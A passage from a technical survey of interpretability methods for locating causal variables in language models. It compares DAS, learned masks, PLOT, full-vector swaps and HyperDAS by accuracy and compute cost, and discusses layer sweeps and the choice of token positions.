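| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) |
| Mask over principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 63 (70) |
| Mask over SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) |
| Full-vector swap | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) |

DAS has the highest average for all three variables. A mask can miss a variable even at the right site because it can only select from the features it is given. In the two-neuron toy network, the direction for *p* lies between the two neurons' axes, so no mask over neurons can isolate it.

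An SAE doesn't reproduce the vector exactly, so Mueller and colleagues add the base's reconstruction error back after swapping features. Any part of the variable in that error keeps its base value, whichever features the mask selects.

The ranking of the feature sets isn't settled. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components did badly on the multiple-choice task because about 100 examples were too few to estimate them well. Chang and colleagues found the reverse order with newly generated prompts for the same task and model. Masks over principal components averaged 86% across the two variables, and masks over neurons averaged 72%. They trained on only 200 pairs, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference. They also tested only sensitive pairs and used a stricter rule for matching the answer. Each mask search took about 14 or 15 minutes, a small fraction of the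 time for the full DAS grid.

### What a selected size means

The selected size can depend on the search method as well as the variable. For the pointer at layer 17 of Gemma, the exhaustive grid selected 32 dimensions, while a guided search with the same seed selected 256. The guided search, by Chang and colleagues, chooses a layer first and runs DAS only at that layer.

Both searches tried the same ten sizes at layer 17 with the same training settings, so their results probably differ because training involves randomness and the scores are too close together to give a stable winner. At an IIA of around 90%, a test on 200 calibration pairs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to change which size scores highest.

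The choice of features has an even larger effect. In the same run and at the same layer, a mask over principal components selected 219 components for the pointer, while a mask over neurons selected 1,152 neurons.

The number of dimensions selected can also be a poor guide to the variable, even when two searches agree on it. In one run on the addition network, the guided and exhaustive searches both selected 2, 8 and 4 dimensions for the three carries, although each carry is a single bit. In a run on the equality network, DAS selected 10 dimensions for one equality and 4 for the other, with an IIA of at least 99% for both. The two equalities have the same role in the algorithm, so nothing in the algorithm explains why one would need more than twice as many dimensions.

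Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test more directly how much subspace size matters. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then looked for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total at all 12 layers. They chose subspaces from the combined activations at all six token positions, which have 4,608 dimensions per layer. Their results were stable across subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

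This supports a wide level range but doesn't show where it begins. Even the total has only 28 possible values, so 27 dimensions could be enough by the earlier rule of thumb, but the smallest size tested was 64. With 256 dimensions, the fit for the total had perfect IIA at every layer. A subspace with under 6% of the dimensions could therefore carry everything about the inputs that the answer depended on. A subspace that is small relative to the vector may still include other variables.

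A successful fit establishes an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed. If 32 dimensions give a high IIA, the swap doesn't need 256. To estimate the minimum, a researcher has to keep reducing the size until IIA falls by more than the sampling error. Each size needs several seeds, because a stuck fit can be mistaken for a subspace that is too small. This takes many fits, but only at sites where the researcher has already found the variable. One moderate size may be enough to compare layers, as it was for GPT-2 small.

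## Sweeping layers coarsely and then refining

With one subspace size per site, a search of Gemma's final token still takes 52 fits. A researcher can reduce this number further by first fitting only every fourth or fifth layer, then fitting the layers around the one with the highest IIA. This works if the variable occupies a long enough run of layers.

### Why neighbouring layers tend to agree

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a variable written at layer 20 is still in the vector at layer 21 unless something cancels it. Swapping the variable has an effect only if a later layer reads it from that token position. The swap therefore works from the point where the network writes the variable until its last read by a later layer. After that, swapping it has no effect, even if it remains in the vector.

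*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these runs in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The paper proposes that the model marks characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, uses these marks to find the position of the correct drink, and looks up the drink at that position. The last two steps resemble the answer pointer and answer token in the multiple-choice task.

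Each experiment tested every layer with 80 base-source pairs. In one pair, the base answer is coffee and the source answer is tea. Swapping the final token's vector at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer beer, which has the same position in the base story as tea has in the source story. Above layer 56, the same swap made the model answer tea. The final token's vector therefore carries the drink's position for 19 layers before the model looks up the drink.

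The run of layers can be much shorter at other tokens. At the drink's own token, swapping the information about which character and container belong to it had the strongest effect at layers 33 to 38. The final token begins to hold the position of the correct drink at layer 34, so it has probably received the necessary information by layer 38.

The edges of a run can also be blurred. In GPT-2 small, Pîslar and colleagues could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11, the last of the 12. Between these layers, the sum of the first two numbers was the most accurate of the partial sums, but it never fully accounted for the model's behaviour. They conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers. If no layer matches a partial sum perfectly, refining the sweep can't find one, and a strict IIA threshold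 would make the run look shorter or absent.

### The risk of stepping over a variable

Suppose a sweep tests every $s$-th layer, starting at a random layer among the first $s$. Any $s$ consecutive layers then contain exactly one tested layer. If a variable is detectable in a run of $w$ layers and $w$ is less than $s$, the chance that the tested layer falls inside the run is $w/s$, so

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \frac{w}{s}$$

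If the run's length $w$ is at least the stride $s$, the sweep always tests a layer in the run. With a stride of 5, it misses a run of one layer 80% of the time and a run of four layers 20% of the time.

The table gives the formula's results for the runs in Llama-3-70B. For the first row, Prakash and colleagues also had to hold the vectors at the drink tokens fixed.

| Information | Token | Layers | Miss at stride 10 | Miss at stride 20 |
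|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of characters and containers | Their own tokens | 20–34 | 0% | 25% |
| Which character and container go with a drink | The drink | 33–38 | 40% | 70% |
| Position of the correct drink | Final token | 34–52 | 0% | 5% |
| The correct drink | Final token | 57–79 | 0% | 0% |

A sweep that starts at layer 0 doesn't have a random starting point. Testing layers 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on always skips layers 33 to 38, however many seeds or training pairs the researcher adds. A second sweep of the layers halfway between would test layer 35 and find that run of layers.

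Refining around the best layer takes up to $s-1$ further layers on each side. For a network with $L$ layers, the total is therefore about

$$\frac{L}{s} + 2(s-1)$$

which is smallest when $s$ is near $\sqrt{L/2}$. For Gemma, a stride of 4 means testing 7 layers and then up to 6 more, so the search covers 13 layers instead of 26. For 80 layers, a stride of 6 takes 14 tests and then up to 10 more. A larger stride reduces the first stage but makes the second one longer, and it raises the risk that the refinement starts in the wrong part of the network.

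Binary search needs fewer tests, but it works only for a variable that stays detectable once it appears. For the correct drink at the final token, swaps fail below a certain layer and succeed from there to the top, so seven tests can locate the change among 80 layers. But swaps for the position of the correct drink fail both below layer 34 and well above layer 52, so a researcher can't tell from a failed test whether to try a higher or lower layer.

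### The map of Alpaca

In the best-known coarse sweep, a 2023 study of Alpaca, Wu and colleagues fitted layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. For the two algorithms that check the amount of money against one or both bounds, IIA was high in two separate regions, in the lower layers soon after the amount and in the higher layers at the end of the prompt.

In the first region, IIA peaked near layer 10 at token position 75, just after the model had processed the amount. For the algorithm with both checks, IIA there was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. It then dropped at positions 76 to 79, which they call bridging tokens, and rose again at the final token in later layers. They infer that the model finishes the checks around position 75 and later copies the results to the final token.

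With this pattern, local refinement can miss a good position. A researcher who starts from the late copy at the final token and tries only neighbouring positions would reach the weak bridging tokens and might stop before position 75. Attention can carry information directly from one column to another, so the positions between two good ones may be weak.

The map also covers only every fifth layer. The true peak at position 75 could be anywhere from layer 6 to layer 14, and the sweep could have missed a run of up to four layers. Fitting the eight untested layers in that range with three seeds each would take 24 fits, or about 36 GPU-hours at an hour and a half per fit. An early version of the paper had the layer numbers flipped, an error since corrected, which would have placed the peak near layer 20 and led to refinement in the wrong part of the network.

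A coarse map may be useful for more than one prompt. Wu and colleagues put 20 unrelated sentences in front of the prompt and retested the alignments. The IIA values across the map correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. When they changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", the correlation was 0.87, and most of the change was in the top layers at the final token. The lower part of the map could therefore guide a search on a related prompt, but the top layers need a new sweep.

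Wu and colleagues had reason to skip layers because they ran DAS, which requires training, at every point of their map. Prakash and colleagues could test every layer of a model ten times larger because their layer-by-layer tests could use full-vector swaps, which need no training.

### Full-vector swaps as a filter

A common way to choose layers is to test all of them with full-vector swaps and run DAS only where the swap works. For Gemma's final token and 200 pairs, the test takes 5,200 altered forward passes, about a quarter as many as a single full-length fit, and no backward passes. Because the test takes so little compute, there is little reason to skip layers in the first stage.

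This filter would have worked well in the belief-tracking study. Prakash and colleagues swapped the full vector and a learned subspace at the final token, and both swaps gave the predicted answers in the same layers. Between layers 34 and 52, the vector seems to hold the position of the drink but not yet the drink itself, so copying the whole vector does little harm.

The filter is less reliable when a vector holds several variables that affect the answer. Mueller and colleagues compared full-vector swaps with DAS for the answer pointer in several models. The table gives the average IIA across layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

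| Model and task | Full-vector swap | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | 46 (68) | 77 (91) |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 49 (99) | 78 (100) |
| Gemma-2-2B, school science | 43 (74) | 76 (88) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, school science | 47 (72) | 74 (84) |

If a researcher required a full-vector swap to reach an IIA of 80% before running DAS on a layer, they would discard every layer in three of the four cases, even though DAS finds the pointer in all of them. It is safer to rank the layers by their full-vector scores and run DAS on the best few, since the top-ranked layer may suit DAS even if its score is low. The averages and maxima don't show whether the two methods rank the layers in the same order.

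The filter can also favour a layer where success is guaranteed. For the answer token, this happens in the final layer at the last token position, so a high score there doesn't show which layer the network uses to look up the letter.

### Two variables that cancel

A full-vector swap can fail completely even at a site that holds the variable under test. Suppose a site holds two variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each 0 or 1, and the network outputs $Z_1 \text{ XOR } Z_2$, which is 1 only when they differ. Both variables are 0 in the base and 1 in the source, so the output is 0 in each case.

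Swapping only $Z_1$ gives the values 1 and 0, and the output changes to 1. Swapping the full vector gives 1 and 1, and the output stays at 0. A researcher looking for $Z_1$ would see no effect from the full swap and might discard the site, although a DAS fit could isolate $Z_1$ and flip the output.

With the same base, the possible sources give these outputs:

| Variables that differ in the source | Predicted output after swapping $Z_1$ | Output after a full-vector swap |
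|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $Z_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The full-vector swap gives the right output for $Z_1$ exactly when $Z_2$ is the same in both inputs, so its IIA is the share of pairs where this holds. That share is 50%, which is chance, when the values are random, and 0% when both variables differ in every pair, so neither score means that $Z_1$ is absent.

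The same problem arises in the Alpaca task. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the base amount is 1.50 dollars with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source amount is 9.50 dollars with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are "no", because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. Replacing only the base's lower-bound check with the source's should change the answer to "yes", since both checks then pass. But at a site that holds both checks, a full-vector swap also copies the source's failed upper-bound check, so the answer stays "no".

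Pairs that differ in only one variable fix this, provided the researcher scores them separately. When only $Z_1$ differs, copying $Z_2$ as well has no effect, and the full-vector swap flips the output as predicted. The equality network from the earlier sections has the same structure as the XOR example, since its output depends on whether the two equalities agree. For this network, Chang and colleagues used 1,000 calibration pairs, half differing only in the first equality and half only in the second. At a site that holds both equalities, a full-vector swap tested for the first equality would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The average over all the pairs would again be 50%.

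They needed both halves because they were choosing the final intervention, which has to change one equality without disturbing the other. A filter only has to find sites worth fitting, so the half that differs in the target variable is enough.

The more lenient test lets through some useless sites. For example, a site that holds only the final output passes when only $Z_1$ differs, because the swap copies the source's output. DAS can reject that site later using pairs in which both variables differ. Each useless site adds a few fits, but a stricter test could discard a good site, and the search would then miss it.

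In the multiple-choice task, the answer token depends on the answer pointer, so the two variables are harder to vary separately. When a pair of inputs differs in the position of the correct option but not in the letters, swapping either variable should produce the same output. Such pairs are useful for a first filter, because a full-vector swap should succeed whether the site holds the pointer, the token or both. Pairs that also change the letters can separate the variables once the researcher runs DAS.

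### Choosing a layer with PLOT

Chang and colleagues' PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) also starts with full-vector swaps, but it compares the whole pattern of output changes instead of only counting correct answers. For Gemma, it chooses a layer for each variable and then searches inside that layer. It uses separate sets of pairs for matching, calibration and testing.

It first computes an effect signature for each variable, which describes how swapping that variable should change the output. The output is a list of 26 numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the predicted letter and 0 elsewhere. On the banana pair with both changes, swapping the pointer changes the answer from D to C, so the signature has −1 at D and +1 at C. Swapping the answer token gives −1 at D and +1 at F.

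PLOT also computes a signature for each layer by swapping the final token's full vector at that layer and recording how much the network's score for each letter changes. For both the pointer and the layers, it averages the changes separately over the three kinds of source prompt, rescales each average to the same length, and joins them into a list of 78 numbers. A layer that holds the pointer should have a signature close to the pointer's.

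Optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost, then matches the two variables to the 26 layers. Each variable starts with half of the total mass, and the cost of moving mass from a variable to a layer rises with the distance between their signatures. The result is a coupling, a table with two rows and 26 columns that records how much mass moves from each variable to each layer.

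In the standard, balanced version, every layer must receive exactly 1/26 of the mass. The pointer has half of the total to send, so it needs at least 13 layers even if only one matches it well. Unbalanced transport replaces this requirement with a penalty. For variable signatures $u_i$, layer signatures $v_j$ and a coupling $\Pi$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\Vert\,\mu\otimes\nu)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_{\text{layers}}\,\Vert\,\nu)$$

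while each variable still sends out exactly half of the mass. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equal shares for the variables and the layers, and $\Pi_{\text{layers}}$ is the total that each layer receives. The term with $\varepsilon$ spreads the mass a little and makes the problem quick to solve. The term with $\beta$ controls how strictly the layers must receive equal shares. With a small $\beta$, irrelevant layers can receive almost nothing.

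For each variable, PLOT takes the six layers with the most mass, tests a full-vector swap at each on 200 calibration pairs, and keeps the layer with the highest IIA. All these pairs are sensitive for the variable, so a swap that does nothing scores zero. PLOT repeats this for several values of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ and chooses the setting with the best average score.

So the final choice still depends on full-vector swaps. If two variables cancel at a layer, the layer can get a misleading signature and fail the calibration test. Transport doesn't remove this problem, so researchers have to choose the calibration pairs carefully.

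Once PLOT has a layer, there are two ways to continue. The first is to run DAS there with all ten subspace sizes, which takes 10 fits per variable. The second avoids training and repeats the matching inside the layer, with blocks of neurons or groups of principal components as the candidates. It then combines up to five of the best groups:

$$h_{\text{base}}+\lambda\sum_j w_jW_j\left(s_j^{\text{source}}-s_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

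Here $s_j$ contains the coordinates of group $j$, $W_j$ turns them back into a full-width vector, and the weights $w_j$ come from the coupling and add up to 1. The strength $\lambda$ ranges from 0.5 to 30. If five groups have equal weights, a strength of 5 gives an ordinary swap. In that case, a strength of 30 moves each group six times the distance to its source value, which may create a vector the network would never produce on its own.

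### 20 fits instead of 520

Chang and colleagues compared these options with the full grid of 520 fits on Gemma. The table gives the mean IIA on sensitive test pairs over five seeds. "One stage" means matching groups from all layers at once, and "two stages" means choosing a layer first.

| Method | Answer pointer | Answer token | Mean IIA | Minutes | DAS fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 509.6 | 520 |
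| PLOT-guided DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25.3 | 20 |
| PLOT, principal components, two stages | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 67.5 | 0 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15.1 | 0 |
| PLOT, principal components, one stage | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 124.7 | 0 |
| PLOT, neuron blocks, two stages | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49.1 | 0 |
| PLOT, neuron blocks, one stage | 0.429 | 0.762 | 0.596 | 112.9 | 0 |

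Guided DAS is about 20 times faster than full DAS, but its mean IIA is 2 points lower. Its 20 fits take 59 seconds each, which is almost 20 of its 25 minutes, so choosing the layers takes less than 6 minutes.

The whole loss is on the pointer, where guided DAS scores about 4 points below full DAS. Its scores also vary more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points compared with 2.8 for full DAS. With only five seeds, the gap could partly be chance, and the choice of layer may also contribute. When Chang and colleagues tested the layer selection separately, unbalanced transport selected layer 17 for the pointer in three seeds and layer 19 in the other two. Full-vector swaps scored about 77% in the layer 17 seeds and 69% in the layer 19 seeds.

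For the answer token, the layer selection chose layer 24, the second from the top, in every seed. Full-vector swaps there scored between 96.5 and 98.5% on the calibration pairs, but guided DAS reached only 86.9% on the test pairs. Training may have overfitted the 200 pairs, since even full-vector swaps did better. Matching principal components also did better than DAS, at 95.8%. A high score for this token at this layer mostly means that the intervention copied an answer the network had already computed.

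PLOT's two-stage matching with principal components avoids gradient training but took more than twice as long as guided DAS. It tries seven ways of grouping the components, four transport settings, five numbers of groups and eight strengths, which can require 1,120 tests for each variable. With 200 pairs per test, that is up to 224,000 altered forward passes. Ten DAS fits take up to 200,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, or fewer if some fits stop early.

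The learned masks over principal components are a strong alternative to guided DAS. Their mean IIA was less than 2 points lower, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. For the pointer, however, guided DAS was 11 points better, so a researcher who needs to isolate that variable has a good reason to use it, even though it takes 10 minutes longer.

### How much the matching rule matters

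Balanced transport failed on the pointer. It chose layer 6 in all five seeds, where a full-vector swap had an IIA of zero. Since the method keeps the best of six candidates, all six must have scored zero. Chang and colleagues attribute this to requiring just two variables to spread their mass over all 26 layers. The late layers match the answer token well, so the balanced version probably pushed the pointer's mass towards early layers, where swapping the final token's vector does nothing. Adding seeds didn't help because the constraint caused the error. A researcher who saw the zero on the calibration pairs would at least know not to start fitting at layer 6.

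Balanced transport did not make this mistake for the answer token, where it chose the same layer as the unbalanced version in every seed. Someone who searched only for that variable would have had no reason to suspect the method.

Chang and colleagues also replaced transport with two simpler rules. One compares the angle between signatures, using cosine similarity. The other doesn't use signatures at all and scores each site directly by its IIA on the matching pairs. They tested these rules with neuron blocks and two stages:

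| Matching rule | Mean IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced transport, default signature | 0.833 | 49.1 |
| Cosine similarity, default signature | 0.800 | 15.6 |
| Unbalanced transport, KL signature | 0.862 | 40.9 |
| Cosine similarity, KL signature | 0.831 | 16.5 |
| Direct IIA | 0.853 | 23.8 |

Direct IIA did better than transport with the default signature and took half as long. Transport did better only with the KL signature, by less than 1 point. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a layer before searching inside it, rather than from the transport step. These comparisons used neuron blocks, so they don't directly measure how well the simpler rules would guide DAS. But PLOT already needs a full-vector swap at each of the 26 layers to compute the signatures, so ranking the layers by IIA is the obvious baseline, and it needs no transport parameters.

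The KL signature records how much the output distribution changes on each pair, but not which letters become more likely. It worked well with two stages but failed when PLOT matched neuron blocks from all layers at once, with a mean IIA below 0.01. Small blocks change the output very little, and unlike the default signature, the KL signature doesn't rescale small effects. That may be why PLOT couldn't pick out the useful blocks with it. A signature that works well for choosing layers can therefore work poorly for searching thousands of smaller sites.

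### Results on addition and equality

On the four-bit addition network, guided DAS first selected one of four timesteps for each of the three carries and then tested five subspace sizes at that timestep, so it needed 15 fits instead of 60. Guided DAS and the full search both had a mean IIA of 0.991 over five seeds, but guided DAS took 15.2 seconds instead of 54.7, making it about 3.6 times as fast.

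In the run that Chang and colleagues describe in detail, PLOT chose the timestep at which the network computes each carry. Balanced transport was good enough here, perhaps because three carries and four timesteps leave little mass for irrelevant timesteps.

Matching without DAS was again slower and less accurate. With two stages, principal components reached 0.936 and neuron blocks 0.792, each in about 20 seconds. With one stage, the scores were 0.900 and 0.767, and the searches took almost 25 seconds.

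On the equality network, PLOT matched the two equalities to all 48 hidden neurons at once, so it didn't need to choose a layer. Its search took 3.9 seconds and reached a mean IIA of 0.993, compared with 184 seconds and 0.997 for full DAS. In one run, the resulting interventions used 6 neurons for one equality and 5 for the other. Geiger and colleagues' search over windows of adjacent neurons did much worse on this task. This may be largely because PLOT can combine neurons from anywhere in the network and adjust how much it changes their values, although each study trained its own networks.

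### One model and one token position

The 20-fold saving comes from one task and one language model with about two billion parameters. Larger models have more layers, so choosing a layer first could save more fits, but the full-vector swaps and the calibration tests would also take longer.

Chang and colleagues gave PLOT only 26 sites to choose from, one per layer, all at the final token. Searching every position in a 60-token prompt would raise that to 1,560 sites, most of them irrelevant. Unbalanced transport is meant for searches with many irrelevant sites, but its success with 26 doesn't establish that six candidates would be enough among 1,560.

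Full DAS, the standard of comparison, also searched only the final token, so the IIA gap between the two searches doesn't include anything that both missed at other token positions. In Alpaca, searching only the final token would have found the late copy of the checks but not the earlier site at position 75. In the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues also tested the letter of the correct option, a position that neither search on Gemma covered.

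## Restricting or learning the token positions

Most researchers use a rule to pick one or a few token positions in advance, so they don't have to fit an intervention at every position. A newer method, HyperDAS, learns the positions during training.

### The final token

The final token is the obvious position to search first, because anything that affects the answer has to reach it eventually. Searching only the final token works for prompts of any length, because every prompt has exactly one. For a 60-token prompt, this reduces the grid from 31,200 fits to 520.

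The rule can miss variables that the network uses at earlier token positions. If a network computes the answer pointer at the letter of the correct option and sends only the letter to the final column, searching every layer of that column would find no pointer. The researcher might then conclude that the network doesn't use one. In other cases, the search finds a later copy of the variable, as it would have for the checks in Alpaca.

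### The last token of a name

For facts about a person or a city, researchers usually choose the last token of the name. Words usually take up one to three tokens, and rare or misspelt words sometimes take up more (Nanda, *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*). "Vienna", for example, can become "Vie" and "nna". The vector at "Vie" can't depend on what comes after it, so "nna" is the first position where the network has the whole name. Choosing the last token also lets researchers compare names of different lengths, for example by pairing the single token "Paris" with "nna".

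The rule became popular through causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models retrieve facts. They gave a model a prompt about a subject, such as the Space Needle, and added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer produced the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring states at the last token of the subject had a strong effect in the middle layers, even though the rest of the prompt comes later. They also edited weights in those layers to change the facts the model produced.

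Many researchers who edit or inspect models now assume that information about an entity is at its last token. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperDAS* that this doesn't hold for every entity, citing Meng's own paper as evidence. Causal tracing also tests something broader than an alignment does. It shows where information about the subject affects the answer, but one attribute of the subject could be elsewhere. In "New York City", for instance, the network may already recognise the city at "York".

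The rule again leaves 520 fits when the prompt has one name, and 2,080 when it has four. Free-form text is harder because it may mention the same person several times, or switch to "she" after the first sentence, and the rule doesn't determine which mention to use.

### Positions matched by their role

A researcher who writes the prompts can choose positions by their role. If every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same order, token 23 always has the same role, and the researcher can compare the same position across prompts.

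If the prompts vary, matching a few important tokens may be enough. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of indirect object identification, a common test task in which a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary". Earlier researchers had picked five roles by hand: "Mary", the first "John", the token after it, the second "John" and the final token. Five positions would take 2,600 fits on the Gemma grid.

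Roles can also depend on the answer. For the multiple-choice task, the MIB benchmark's example submission, *mib-causalvariable-example / token_position.py* by amueller, has a rule for each of the benchmark's two positions. To find the correct option's letter, the script runs the high-level model on the prompt to get the answer pointer, then searches the prompt for that option's letter and counts the tokens up to it.

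This rule is easy to implement incorrectly. The script selects the first standalone capital letter that matches the correct option. But the benchmark's prompts contain sentences such as "A box is brown", so when the correct letter is A, the script selects the article at the start of that sentence, where the model hasn't yet processed the colour or the options. The script gives no error, and the IIA at this position would fall for a reason unrelated to the network.

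Even a correct rule covers only the roles the researcher thought of. Attention can copy information to any later token, including a full stop or a bracket, and the network may then use that copy. A researcher who lists only meaningful words will never search those positions.

### Labelled spans

A researcher could avoid picking positions by giving each part of the network one score for the whole prompt. Automatic methods for finding circuits commonly do this by scoring the edges, or connections between components, and adding up each edge's scores over all positions.

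Haklay and colleagues show two problems with adding an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5, even though it matters at both. An edge that scores 2 at each of 60 positions totals 120 and so outranks an edge that scores 100 at a single position. They measured both effects in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Allowing scores of opposite sign to cancel changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%. Ranking edges by their total score instead of their highest score at any position also changed about 17%. Rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data differed by only about 4%, so sampling noise doesn't explain either change.

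They therefore keep positions separate but group tokens into labelled spans that can vary in length. In a prompt that begins "The war lasted from the year 1741", the span labelled "subject" contains the word "war". In another prompt, the same span can contain the two tokens of "Black Plague". A schema is a list of these spans, which must cover the whole prompt and appear in the same order in every example.

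The method first scores the edges between individual tokens. It then adds the scores for each pair of spans, averages over the examples and builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. Scores within a span are summed with their signs and can still cancel, so long spans bring back part of the original problem.

To avoid writing schemas by hand, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose three schemas from different samples of the data and combine them. Claude then labelled the tokens in every prompt. In one version, they also marked tokens whose gradient scores in the network under study were above average, so that important tokens could have their own spans in the schema.

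The marks helped on prompts about years. The network has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41, so the last two digits of the first year matter most. The human schema and the one Claude made with the marks both put these digits in their own span. Without the marks, Claude grouped all four digits together, and small circuits built from that schema reproduced the network's behaviour less well.

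Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits that separated token positions matched the full model's answers at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. Automatic schemas made with the marks did about as well as human ones. They did slightly better for indirect object identification in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because researchers had designed the human schema for GPT-2 small. A list of positions that works for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

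Haklay and colleagues did not test spans with DAS, and they suggest comparing DAS results with and without separate positions. A circuit can include all the tokens in a span, but for an interchange intervention the researcher must also choose which source vector replaces which base vector. This choice is unclear when the spans differ in length, as with "War", which has one vector, and "Black Plague", which has at least two. The researcher could use the last token of each span, which extends the rule for names to the whole prompt.

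The table gives the number of fits under each rule for a 60-token prompt, with the same two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes as before.

| Positions fitted | Number of fits |
|---|---|
| Final token, or last token of one name | 520 |
| Final token and letter of the correct option | 1,040 |
| Five hand-picked roles | 2,600 |
| Last token of each of eight spans | 4,160 |
| Every position, paired with the same position in the source | 31,200 |
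| Every pair of base and source positions | 1,872,000 |

### What the MIB benchmark asks for

MIB's causal-variable track doesn't require entrants to use particular positions or layers. Entrants to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on the benchmark, upload a trained featurizer (a map from the activation vector to new coordinates, such as a DAS rotation), its inverse, the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable, and a script that defines the token positions. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) say the script is necessary only when the positions vary between prompts. The organisers then run the interventions on a hidden test set and report the average IIA across layers and the best layer.

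The competition produced little evidence about how to choose positions. One team entered this track, with two methods that both added non-linear functions to the official DAS baseline. They improved the scores, raising the average IIA for the continent of a city in Llama-3.1 8B from 75% to 83 or 84%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible featurizer can find variables that the network doesn't have, and they call for more controls.

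A later leaderboard entry, *PLOT-DAS*, selects token positions. It adapts the method of Chang and colleagues, first matching variables to layers and then to positions within each chosen layer. It keeps one or two positions per layer and trains DAS only there. According to its documentation, it trains at 2 to 6 sites for each combination of task, model and variable, instead of 72. The results were within the seed-to-seed variation of ordinary DAS on 5 of the 11 combinations scored by IIA.

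These results are self-reported, and on the other six combinations the method didn't match DAS. The 72 sites also can't include every token in the prompt, because a 60-token prompt in Gemma has 1,560 combinations of layer and position. The entry shows that a search can sometimes narrow a list of hand-picked positions, but it doesn't test whether the search can find a position nobody listed.

One of its scores also shows how the choice of positions can distort a result. For the answer token on school science questions, Gemma reached an IIA of 0.999, while the trained rotations scored between 0.04 and 0.79. The high score came from the final token at layer 25, the top layer, which the method hadn't selected. The benchmark's code scores every listed position in a chosen layer and swaps the full vector wherever the entrant supplies no rotation. At the final token in the top layer, that swap copies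 the source's answer directly. The entry's documentation describes this effect.

### How HyperDAS selects tokens

HyperDAS learns the positions and the subspace in the same training run. It uses a hypernetwork, a second network whose output determines how to intervene in the first. The researcher must still choose the layer and the number of dimensions in the subspace. Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions on Llama3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and settled on 128.

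The hypernetwork is an eight-layer transformer whose input includes a description of the variable in ordinary language, such as "the country of a city". It can also attend to the target network's vectors on the base and source prompts, at every layer. Its last output vector, the concept vector, therefore depends on both the description and the two prompts.

HyperDAS then scores every pair of a base token and a source token at the chosen layer. For each pair, it concatenates the two vectors, reduces them to the width of one vector with a learned linear map, and compares the result with the concept vector. Each base token also gets a score for keeping its own vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights $G$ between 0 and 1. If $h_b$ is the vector at base token $b$ and $s_c$ is the vector at source token $c$, the replacement for $h_b$ is the weighted sum

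$$\tilde h_b = G_{b,\text{keep}}\,h_b + \sum_c G_{b,c}\,s_c$$

Suppose the base contains "Vienna is" and the source contains "love Paris". With invented numbers, the weights could be:

| Base token | "love" | "Paris" | Keep own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vie" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "nna" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "is" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The replacement for "nna" is then mostly the vector from "Paris", while the replacement for "Vie" is 60% its own vector and 35% the vector from "Paris". These fractions allow gradient descent to learn the choice of tokens, just as the smooth boundaries in Boundless DAS allow it to learn the subspace size.

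### Changing the subspace with a reflection

Different variables need different subspaces, but HyperDAS doesn't store a separate matrix for each one. It learns a shared matrix $R'$ and computes a vector $v$ from the concept vector with a small network. It then applies a Householder transformation:

$$R = R'H, \qquad H = I - \frac{2\,v v^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}$$

$H$ is a reflection that reverses the component of any vector along $v$ and leaves the component orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows of $R$ remain orthonormal. HyperDAS performs the swap at every base token at once, using the usual DAS formula with $\tilde h_b$ in place of the source vector.

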